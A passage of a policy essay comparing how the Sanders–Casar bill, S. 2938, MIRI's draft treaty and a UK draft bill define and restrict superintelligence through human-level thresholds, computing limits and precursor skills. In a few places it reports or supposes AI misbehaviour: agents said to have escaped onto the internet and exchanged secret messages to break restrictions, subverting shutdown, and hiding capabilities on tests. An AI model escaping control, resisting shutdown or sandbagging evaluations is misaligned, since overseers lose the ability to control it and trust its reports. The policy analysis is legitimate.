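| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks (Statement) | +7.8 |

If "top expert" instead means the 99th percentile, full AGI requires a gain of only 2.8 and falls below both of the institute's lines. Aguirre's text refers to "top human expert level", but the accompanying table has only "expert level", so it is unclear which percentile applies.

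Aguirre also allows for general AI below the line. The "Tool AI" that the essay recommends combines human-competitive general AI with narrow AI and guaranteed control. This argument from usefulness is more specific than the one in the press release, but it adds the condition that control be guaranteed. Aguirre does not treat average-level AI as safe merely because many people can match it. As Keep the Future Human notes, such AI never tires, runs faster on more computing power, and can be copied together with everything it has learned. Comparing AI with individual people cannot capture the difference between one average worker and a thousand copies of that worker running day and night.

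### Criticism of a human-level crime

The case for a high line is strongest where the penalty is prison. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, their summary covered AI that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it was, and AGI means human-level AI, the proposed crime covered a product already on the market. The crime would also have been broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", the word in the bill's title. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the term generally refers to AI that surpasses AGI as well as current models.

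The sponsors' reasons also support a higher line. In the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar called on Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control". An AI that only matches people at a broad range of tasks may not be too powerful to control, so the definition covered more than that aim required.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who usually argues for stricter AI regulation, opposed the bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad" and said it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, or measure it with standard tests, and feared that authoritarians could play games with its rules. His objections carry weight because he told the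 Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a pause of several years. But only the objection about benchmarking concerns how the law would identify superintelligence. A ban that set the bar above every human would still be permanent and unilateral, so Marcus would presumably oppose it as well.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September partly answers the criticism. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it defines superintelligence as AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is no longer enough, and "most" has replaced "a broad range". But the definition still doesn't specify which humans the AI must beat. The hypothetical AI would be illegal if "human" means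 the median person, but legal if it means the best. If it is illegal, its developers could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Not everyone who shares the sponsors' fears supported the new wording. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that the problem needed "a more measured approach". He did not say in his statement what that approach would be.

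Del Schlangen made a more detailed legal criticism in the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill also bans AI with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors have said that today's models can do this, so Schlangen concludes that by their own account the bill would outlaw AI now in use. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

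Most of this criticism would still apply if the bill defined superintelligence as AI that beats every human alive, because the list of precursors would remain. The exception is recklessness, which in criminal law generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Whether a developer is doing so depends on where the line is. A company whose model is close to the median on many tasks runs an obvious risk of crossing a median line with its next training run, but it may be nowhere near a line above all humans. The higher line would therefore expose far fewer people to prosecution for work that is now routine.

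### Whether anyone would notice in time

A high line has its own risk. The technology blogger Ganglani (2026) writes in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a line that is too wide outlaws ordinary frontier research, while one that is too narrow "catches nothing until it is too late". The second danger is worse for a ban on superintelligence than for most laws, because the ban's supporters believe that people could not control a superintelligence. If they are right, a regulator who discovers a violation may no longer be able to do anything about it.

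Developers are likely to discover late that a model has crossed the line, because they learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. If they test at fixed intervals, a model can be past the line by as much as AI has improved since the last round. This matters less when the line is near the median, because many people can still outperform a model one standard deviation past it. When the line is above the best human, nobody can outperform a model that has crossed it. Faster progress lets models get further past the line between tests. Reason reports a METR estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research. At double the pace, a regulator that kept the same testing timetable could find models twice as far past the line.

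AI's uneven abilities add to the problem. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects future AI to be far ahead of people in some important areas while still lagging in others. A system that is still legal but good at programming better AI might set off a rapid series of improvements and soon cross the line. A distant line can also make people complacent. The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that demanding definitions of AGI let people forget how close they are to a very powerful technology.

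OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how hard it is to decide when AI has reached such a line. According to *Keep the Future Human*, leaked documents reportedly revealed that the two companies had once defined AGI as AI that earned OpenAI $100 billion, which is easy to measure but has little to do with ability. Under their agreement of October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide. A criminal ban would face a further difficulty, because the panel starts work when OpenAI makes a claim, and no developer would volunteer that it had built something illegal.

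Supporters of a high line can reply that the law need not wait for a finished superintelligence. The Statement's signatories want to prohibit its development, and they say leading companies have the stated goal of building it. A court could infer from a company's plans and spending that it was trying to build superintelligence, well before any model outperformed everyone. This would catch a company that announced its aim, but not one that crossed the line unintentionally as it kept improving its products.

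The better reply is to make developers prove safety before they build. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, described it in Hardin's press release as a proposal to "require adequate safety measures", not a ban in the usual sense. Aguirre has proposed wording for such a rule, which Marcus quotes with approval as a model for a revised bill. Under his wording, developers could keep building narrow tools, as well as systems they reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

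This rule compares new AI with existing AI, so it does not depend on anyone noticing that an AI has overtaken the best humans. That comparison is much easier to make because both systems can take the same tests. The rule still relies on forecasts, because a developer has to estimate a model's capability before training it. It also gives up part of the high line's appeal, because a general system at the level of a competent professional would no longer be legal by default if it was at or near the frontier. Its developer would first have to prove that people could control it. Someone who favours a high line because of the danger of uncontrollable AI can accept that condition more easily than someone who mainly wants human-level AI to stay on the market.

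## The case for a ban that starts at human level

The clearest example of a ban that starts at human level is the first version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Under the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026, an AI is a superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The performance test covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The danger test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

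The performance test also covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. Developers often improve a finished model by training it a little more or connecting it to tools such as a web browser. If a week of such work would raise all of a model's scores by half a standard deviation, the model would be illegal even at half a standard deviation below human level. The summary sets no limit on how much work counts as easy.

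The danger test does not compare an AI with humans, so a system that was superb at breaking into computer networks might meet it without being able to write a decent essay. The test addresses the sponsors' main fear directly, but nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether an AI could overthrow a government. The performance test can serve as a rough proxy for danger because anyone can measure how well an AI does ordinary tasks. Where to draw the line then depends on the level of performance at which danger begins.

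Anyone who violated the ban or attempted to would face up to 20 years in prison, a maximum that Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

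The sponsors published the bill's full text when they introduced it on 23 September. Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that the pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, it would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

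### Four descriptions of one ban

The sponsors described the ban in three ways on the day they announced it, and their bill contains a fourth description. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". In his own post, which Axios quotes, Sanders describes superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate beyond people's control.

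The table shows how far the scores of the invented AI from the earlier sections must rise before each of the four wordings would ban it. Here, "a broad range" means five of the ten tasks and "most" means six. Two of the wordings mention no tasks, so for those the table uses the AI's average score, which is 2.25. If people's abilities correlate at 0.5, the best average among 8 billion people is about 4.7.

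| Wording | If "human" means the median person | If "human" means the best person |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks (summary, 3 September) | Already applies | +4.5 |
| Surpasses human intelligence (press release, 3 September) | Already applies | +2.4 |
| Smarter than any human (Sanders's post, 3 September) | Not a possible reading | +2.4 |
| Beats human performance in most domains or tasks (bill, 23 September) | Already applies | +4.8 |

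Only Sanders's post makes clear which humans AI is compared with, and that choice affects where the line falls far more than the other differences in wording do. If all four wordings compare AI with the best person, their lines are within 2.4 standard deviations of each other. Switching from the best person to the median moves the summary's line by 6.3 standard deviations.

The change from "match or exceed" to "beats" makes little difference by itself, because an AI just above the median already beats it. The verb matters mainly as a clue to whether the drafters had in mind human-level AI ("match") or something more ("beats").

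The sponsors' documents are also inconsistent about systems that resist being switched off. The press release lists AI with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among the things the bill would ban. In the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which implies that a developer could fix the system and keep it. Inconsistencies like this suggest that the sponsors' offices had not settled the details by 3 September, so the word "match" is weak evidence that the sponsors deliberately chose to ban human-level AI.

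### What the sponsors probably meant

Sanders's other statements are about AI that escapes human control, and they don't argue for stopping at the level of a typical adult. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders warned that a super-intelligent AI could replace humans "in controlling the planet". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders drafted in March, quotes the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which was about AI that outperforms all humans. On the day the sponsors introduced the ban, Sanders asked in an interview in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) whether people really wanted an AI that could act independently of human control once it became "smarter than human beings".

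The design of the bill suggests the same. A temporary pause followed by charters makes sense only if the sponsors expect much advanced AI to be legal eventually. If the permanent ban covered everything at or above the median, the department could charter only systems that were worse than a typical person at most tasks, and it would be odd to create a cabinet department for that. Roll Call also reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but narrow tools might deliver some of those, so his remark is consistent with either line.

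The word "superintelligence" in the bill's title is a poor guide to what the bill covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump issued an executive order in September telling federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". An official who follows the order may now use the word for an ordinary chatbot. Sanders and Casar obviously didn't mean that, so their definition has to distinguish superintelligence from ordinary AI.

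### Where the phrase came from

The summary's performance test closely follows an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Like the summary, the bill covers AI that has certain characteristics or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. One is the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". The summary repeats this almost word for word, with "a broad range of" in place of "most", so its drafters probably started from the bill.

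S. 2938 has two further conditions, and an AI must meet all three to be a superintelligence. It must be able to pursue broad objectives autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". An AI that matched people at most tasks but stopped after each answer to wait for instructions would fail the autonomy condition. It could still be a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar summary.

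An earlier Senate bill, from July 2025, defined artificial *general* intelligence (AGI) as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Within a few months, S. 2938 used nearly the same performance test to define superintelligence. The two definitions differ mainly in S. 2938's added conditions on autonomy and self-modification.

| Text | Term | Human performance required | Other conditions | Main consequence |
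|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, July 2025 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed, on most cognitive tasks | None about autonomy or self-modification | A steering committee studies it |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed, across most domains or tasks | Long autonomous operation and potential self-modification | A testing programme studies it |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed, across a broad range of domains or tasks | None (the danger test is an alternative) | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

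Hawley and Blumenthal could define superintelligence loosely because hardly anything in S. 2938 depends on the definition. The bill's duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not those systems are close to superintelligence. The developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers learned in training) on request. Those who refused, or who released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence, and would propose responses, up to nationalisation. An overly broad definition would only add unnecessary material to a report to Congress.

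Sanders and Casar put the phrase into a criminal prohibition, where someone could go to prison because of the same loose wording. Most likely, the early trigger came with the borrowed wording and the sponsors didn't set out to ban human-level AI. They appear to have abandoned that trigger within three weeks, since the bill they introduced dropped both "match" and "a broad range". But someone changed "most" to "a broad range" in the summary and left out two conditions. Both changes made the ban stricter, and a drafter who wanted to stop AI early would have made them too.

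The people who endorsed the bill also argued about superintelligence. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports a ban on developing it "for the foreseeable future". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty aimed at superintelligence, and a British bill reported on by Pinsent Masons has the same target. Even Anthony Aguirre, who advocates banning AGI, wants a line well above the median. There are still good reasons to consider a line at human level, whatever the bill's sponsors intended.

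### Copies and speed

Aguirre's observation that AI never tires and can be copied supports drawing the line lower than Aguirre does. Suppose that each copy of an average AI works at ten times human speed, around the clock. Each copy does as much work as 42 people working 40 hours a week, and 10,000 copies do as much as 420,000 people. A ban that applied only once a single system outperformed the best humans would allow all 10,000 copies, because each one is only average.

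The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the world's effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to a third. These factors multiply to about 11. If the trend lasted another decade, the world could run 10 billion copies for every AI system it can run now. Even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues say that newer models might need much more computing power, which would slow the fall in cost.

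Large groups of AI agents have already escaped their developers' control. In July 2026, according to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The agents did not need to be better than every human at nearly everything to do this. Someone who wants the law to apply before people lose control of AI can reasonably conclude that a ban starting above the level of the best humans would come too late.

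The best reply is that numbers are a poor substitute for ability. Ten thousand people who cannot follow a mathematical proof will not find the mistake in it by working together. Numbers do help when each attempt has its own small chance of success. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 63%, and 50,000 attempts with a probability of over 99%:

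P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

But copies of one model have had the same training and tend to have the same blind spots, so if one copy cannot solve a problem, the other 49,999 may fail in the same way, whereas a crowd of humans is more varied. Somebody must also recognise the successful attempt among the failures, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

This reply works better for difficult science than for fraud, propaganda or hacking, where an average level of skill repeated a million times can do enormous damage. Genewein and colleagues also treat large collectives of AI agents as one possible route to superintelligence, so a group of average copies may not be average. Still, if the danger comes from numbers, a law could limit how many copies a company runs without restricting each copy's ability. That limit would need constant enforcement as costs fell, though.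 If they fell fourfold each year, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies today would pay for 64,000 in three years.

### Automated AI research

A second reason to stop at human level is that AI able to do AI research might advance from there to superintelligence very quickly. Genewein and colleagues explain that feedback between better AI and faster research could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as AI improves.

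A simple example shows why that would matter to a legislature. Suppose that AI's research ability takes a year to double, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, and however many there are, the total never reaches 24 months. Ten doublings would multiply the ability by about 1,000. Here is how long they would take under three assumptions:

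| Each doubling takes | Time for the first doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 1 year | Just under 2 years |
| As long as the last | 1 year | 10 years |
| Twice as long as the last | 1 year | 1,023 years |

AI's research ability doubles in the first year in all three cases, so a government that watched this happen could not tell whether it had one more year or a thousand. If the first assumption is right, a law has to apply close to the start, because a court case alone could take longer than the remaining nine doublings. According to Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that people could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

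Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems normally slows long before it becomes infinite. They add that the automation of AI research has only just begun, so it is unclear at what point obstacles will slow it. Research may run short of computing power for experiments, or each advance may be harder to find than the last. This uncertainty favours caution, but it doesn't show that the fast case is likely.

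A more damaging objection is that the median human cannot do AI research. Most adults cannot program, let alone design a better way of training a model. An AI could therefore match the median person on most tasks and still be useless in a research laboratory. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system might also run a laboratory's experiments superbly while being worse than most people at half of all other tasks. If automated research is the danger, the baseline should be AI researchers' performance on their own tasks.

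Supporters of a median line could answer that a developer with a broadly human-level system would soon train it to do research, because the rewards would be so large. That is plausible, but it is a reason to watch research ability closely, and the bill of 23 September already does this separately from the performance test. The bill's ban on precursor traits covers AI that can automate AI research and, as Roll Call reports, AI that can modify its own functions.

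### A margin for error

A legislature that feared AI more capable than the best humans might set the legal line lower, in case tests underestimated what an AI could do. Engineers similarly set a bridge's weight limit below the load at which they expect it to collapse.

How far below the best human the line can be set depends on how inaccurate the tests are. Suppose the best human alive scores about 6.3 on a task, and the test is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which would make it a rather poor test. An AI level with the best human would then score below 4.0 only 1% of the time, because 4.0 is 2.3 standard deviations below 6.3. A regulator willing to miss 1 such system in 100 could set the line at 4.0, a level that about 1 person in 30,000 reaches.

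The same reasoning would justify a line at the median only if the error had a standard deviation of 2.7. A test with that much error would place an AI of median ability above the 99th percentile about one time in five, and no sensible regulator would use it. Random error therefore supports a line somewhat below the best humans, but nowhere near the median. The time between tests adds to the margin needed, though testing more often is a less drastic remedy than banning human-level AI.

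Deception is a bigger problem than random error. The U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal counts an AI deceiving its operators by "hiding its true capabilities" as "scheming behavior". Averaging several tests does not remove this error, because the AI deliberately underperforms on every test. Such an AI could stay legal by scoring just below whatever line the law set, including the median.

A low line would at least make the deception harder to keep up. Few people would notice if an AI concealed an ability to design new computer chips, but to stay below the median on most tasks, it would have to perform badly at reading, writing and planning, which customers see it do every day. A model that wrote excellent reports for clients and then failed a government reading test would attract attention. This is a real advantage. The main objection is that the law would give up every legal use of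 human-level AI to catch systems that hide their abilities. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by comparing a model's test results with its performance at work.

### Jobs

Superintelligence is least relevant to the argument about jobs. An employer needs only an AI that does its accountants' work acceptably and costs less than they do, even if it isn't better than every accountant alive. Anyone who thinks governments should prevent mass unemployment therefore has a reason to act when AI reaches the level of an ordinary worker, and possibly a little earlier, since a new system may be too expensive at first. An AI that needed $1 million of computing to do one accountant's work for a year would replace nobody. If the cost fell fourfold each year, as in the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, it would be $62,500 after two years and less than $16,000 after three.

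A median line across most cognitive tasks is in the wrong place for this argument. People lose jobs to systems that can do their particular jobs. A translation program can put translators out of work without being able to plan a project or read a diagram, and a ban on general AI would not cover it. Conversely, a general AI might match the median person on most tasks but make too many mistakes for employers to trust it alone with any whole job. A law meant to protect employment would be based on how employers use AI in each job.

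Governments can also deal with lost wages without banning the technology. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a separate June 2026 bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Sanders said then that unchecked AI and robotics threatened Americans' jobs, so his answer to that threat includes sharing the companies' wealth. The fund would lose much of its value if another Sanders bill outlawed human-level AI, which those companies hope to sell. This also suggests that Sanders did not intend the ban to start at human level.

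Sharing the profits from AI would not satisfy everyone who worries about work. A public fund can replace a salary, but not the bargaining power people have because employers need them. People also might not be able to move to the tasks AI still did badly. Genewein and colleagues expect such tasks to become bottlenecks in the economy, which would raise their value and give companies a stronger reason to automate them next. Someone who wants people to remain necessary might still favour a ban at human level, and would have to defend it even if human-level AI were perfectly safe and everyone shared in the profits.

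## Proposals that define superintelligence high but stop work earlier

A law can define superintelligence as something catastrophic and still stop developers long before they build it. Two proposals do this by restricting precursors, meaning the computing power, skills and research that lead towards it. One is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the other is a British bill. Neither compares AI with a typical human, so nobody has to decide who counts as typical. But both could stop work on systems far short of superintelligence, including some that are worse than the median person at most tasks.

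### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published MIRI's proposed treaty in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards ASI until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

The treaty defines ASI as AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. "Superhuman" implies a comparison with people, but it hardly matters which people, because the test is whether the AI could destroy everyone. The second test in the Sanders–Casar summary is similar but only requires the ability to disempower humanity.

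The treaty limits the computing used in training, so enforcing it doesn't depend on finding an AI that meets this definition. It bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for smaller ones. For further training of an existing model, the cap is 10^23. The treaty presumes that developers who break these limits without authorisation are trying to create ASI. A company that used 2 × 10^24 operations could not defend itself by showing that it only wanted a better chatbot.

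A thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations in about 23 days at half their peak speed. To prevent secret training, the treaty bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half speed, they would take four years to reach the upper limit, so breaking it in secret with a single group of chips is impractical. But an unmonitored group of 16 could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 15 days.

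Limits on computing also weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues, like Genewein and colleagues, cite a rate of progress at which the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations with the original methods. The treaty therefore also bans research into better ways to train general AI. Its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the computing limit effective.

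These proposals are meant to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. Such an AI could invent training methods efficient enough to get around the limits on chips. Governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

Scher and colleagues propose the computing limit to stop development before AGI, which they define as AI at human level across *all* cognitive domains. An AI could match the median person on most tasks well before that, so this aim does not put the line at the median. Developers would have to obey the computing limit itself rather than the aim behind it.

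### The UK bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law.

ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an ASI system as any AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to subvert, circumvent or otherwise defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This is a much lower bar than the ability to destroy humanity. An AI that could only break into computer networks might qualify if it could cripple the police and the intelligence services.

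Sobel also proposed a different definition in 2026. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, "and upend international stability". An AI would have to be able to do all three to meet this definition, whereas the bill requires only a threat to one country.

The introduced bill seems to keep the May definition. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition with "capability" instead of the draft's "capabilities", which makes no obvious legal difference. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, quotes the same ban as the draft, on "the development, deployment and operation" of ASI systems, but gives the bill's title without "Security". The offences and penalties below come from the May draft, and the introduced version may differ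 in detail.

#### Skills and research

The draft requires ministers to list four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. An AI counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill with no more than token human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material improvement" in the skills, for example by filtering training data. They would also have to manage other abilities that might carry over to these skills, such as programming, which helps with hacking.

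Under the draft, deliberately training an AI to be better at one of the four skills would be a crime because it would count as facilitating the development of ASI. Recklessly facilitating it would also be a crime. If a skill has materially improved, the court would presume a substantial risk of developing ASI or helping someone else to do so. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person would not have. A breach of the official precautions could be enough to show this unless the developer had evidence to the contrary.

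A separate offence applies to anyone who intentionally works towards AI that can do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no human has approved them before each stage. Prosecutors would not have to show that the research was likely to lead to ASI.

Automating AI research would carry the same penalties as building ASI. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a further fine for each day the offence continued. A company with a turnover of £50 billion could be fined up to £5 billion at once and nearly £7 million a day. The court would also have to order the destruction of the models involved, unless it needed them as evidence.

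The draft has no equivalent of the treaty's 10^24 limit on computing power. The largest suppliers of AI computing would have to record who used it and for what, but a developer that obeyed the other rules could train a model of any size.

#### The government's response

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government opposes the bill, calling a ban the wrong approach, but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan gives 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, its first full debate. Bills like this rarely become law without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs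 often use them to draw attention to an issue.

### Acting before the harm

Lawyers can object to defining AI by its outcome, because a ban on AI that causes human extinction would be broken only once no one was left to enforce it. A workable ban has to apply to something a court can identify before the harm occurs.

This objection does not strictly apply to the wording of the MIRI and ControlAI definitions, which cover AI that *could* do the damage, whether or not it has. It still applies to the evidence, because somebody has to prove that the AI could do it and, as with the Sanders–Casar danger test, nobody can safely let the model try. If prosecutors showed that a model had broken into a copy of the police computer network, the defence could reply that the real police would have noticed and unplugged it.

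Precursor rules give a court something easier to prove than superintelligence itself. Arms control works in much the same way, with nuclear inspectors accounting for the ingredients of a bomb before one is built. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity because a country might be able to make a bomb from it. MIRI's computing limit has the same advantage. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 operations before starting it, and an inspector could estimate its size by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

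ControlAI's draft has no such number, but it lets ministers act early. If one of the four skills is *approaching* a level that threatens national security, they can order a developer to stop for up to six months, even if it has broken no rule. They can renew the order if they explain why to Parliament. The draft's main offence also covers attempts, whether or not they succeed. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had urged this approach, calling for a ban on "the pursuit of superintelligence".

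The comparison with plutonium is weak in one respect. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing would produce ASI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as a reason to set the limit low.

People can also satisfy a precursor rule without reducing the danger. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons defined many of these weapons partly by features such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without those features. An AI developer might keep its training run under 10^24 operations and improve the model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues mention early signs of such a shift and warn that their treaty could become less effective if governments delay. A rule based on ControlAI's four skills is harder to get around because the skills are closer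 to the danger, but they are also much harder to measure than the amount of computing.

### Where the limits fall relative to the median

Computing power has no fixed relationship to ability, so the treaty's limit could be above or below the level of the median human. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both were near the frontier in 2025 and are over the limit. DeepSeek presented R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and Aguirre rated o1 at average human level. If that rating is right, the treaty would have stopped developers in 2025 from training another model of roughly median ability in the same way.

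But the level of capability that the limit allows would rise as training methods improved. At the same threefold rate, a model that takes 4 × 10^24 operations to train now would take fewer than 10^24 in about 15 months, so a limit that was below the median at first could soon be above it. The ban on research is meant to prevent this. If it worked, new models would stay at roughly the level that 10^24 operations could produce when the treaty came into force. That level would depend mainly on the date, whereas a median line depends on how well people perform. If countries had agreed to the treaty in 2015, the level would have been far below the median person's on most tasks, and the later they agree, the higher it will be.

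The treaty also lets people keep using existing models, however good they are. A median ban would make those models illegal if they met its test. This gives someone who wants to keep current tools but fears future ones a strong reason to prefer the treaty. The treaty is much less useful to someone who wants to protect jobs, because employers could keep replacing people with the AI they already have.

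The British draft compares an AI's skill with its own earlier skill rather than with a human's. A model that went from terrible to bad at manipulating people might have improved materially. How this relates to the median depends on the skill. Most adults cannot break into a secure network or design a weapon, so an AI that is any use at these things already exceeds the median person. But the draft's test for making money is whether an AI can independently obtain enough to pay for things such as services or staff, and an ordinary adult with a salary can pay for a plumber. An AI that learned to run a small online shop could meet this test while earning less than the median worker.

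The table compares these rules with a ban on AI that matches the median person on most tasks. "Precautions" means those the British draft would require.

| Activity | Median ban | MIRI treaty | UK draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an existing model that matches the median on most tasks | Illegal | Legal | Legal, unless it is an ASI system |
| Training a new model with 10^25 operations that stays below the median on most tasks | Legal | Illegal | Legal with precautions |
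| Training a new model with 10^23 operations that reaches the median on most tasks | Illegal | Legal with approval | Legal with precautions |
| Training a small, specialised AI to hack without human direction | Legal | Legal if the run is below 10^22 operations | Illegal |
| Developing AI that designs better general AI without human approval | Depends on its other abilities | Illegal | Illegal |

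A median ban is stricter than these proposals in some cases and looser in others. The treaty bans the model in the second row, which a median law would allow, and allows the model in the third row, which a median law would ban. Neither proposal is a ban on human-level AI, although both could prevent people from building it.

### Breadth and clarity

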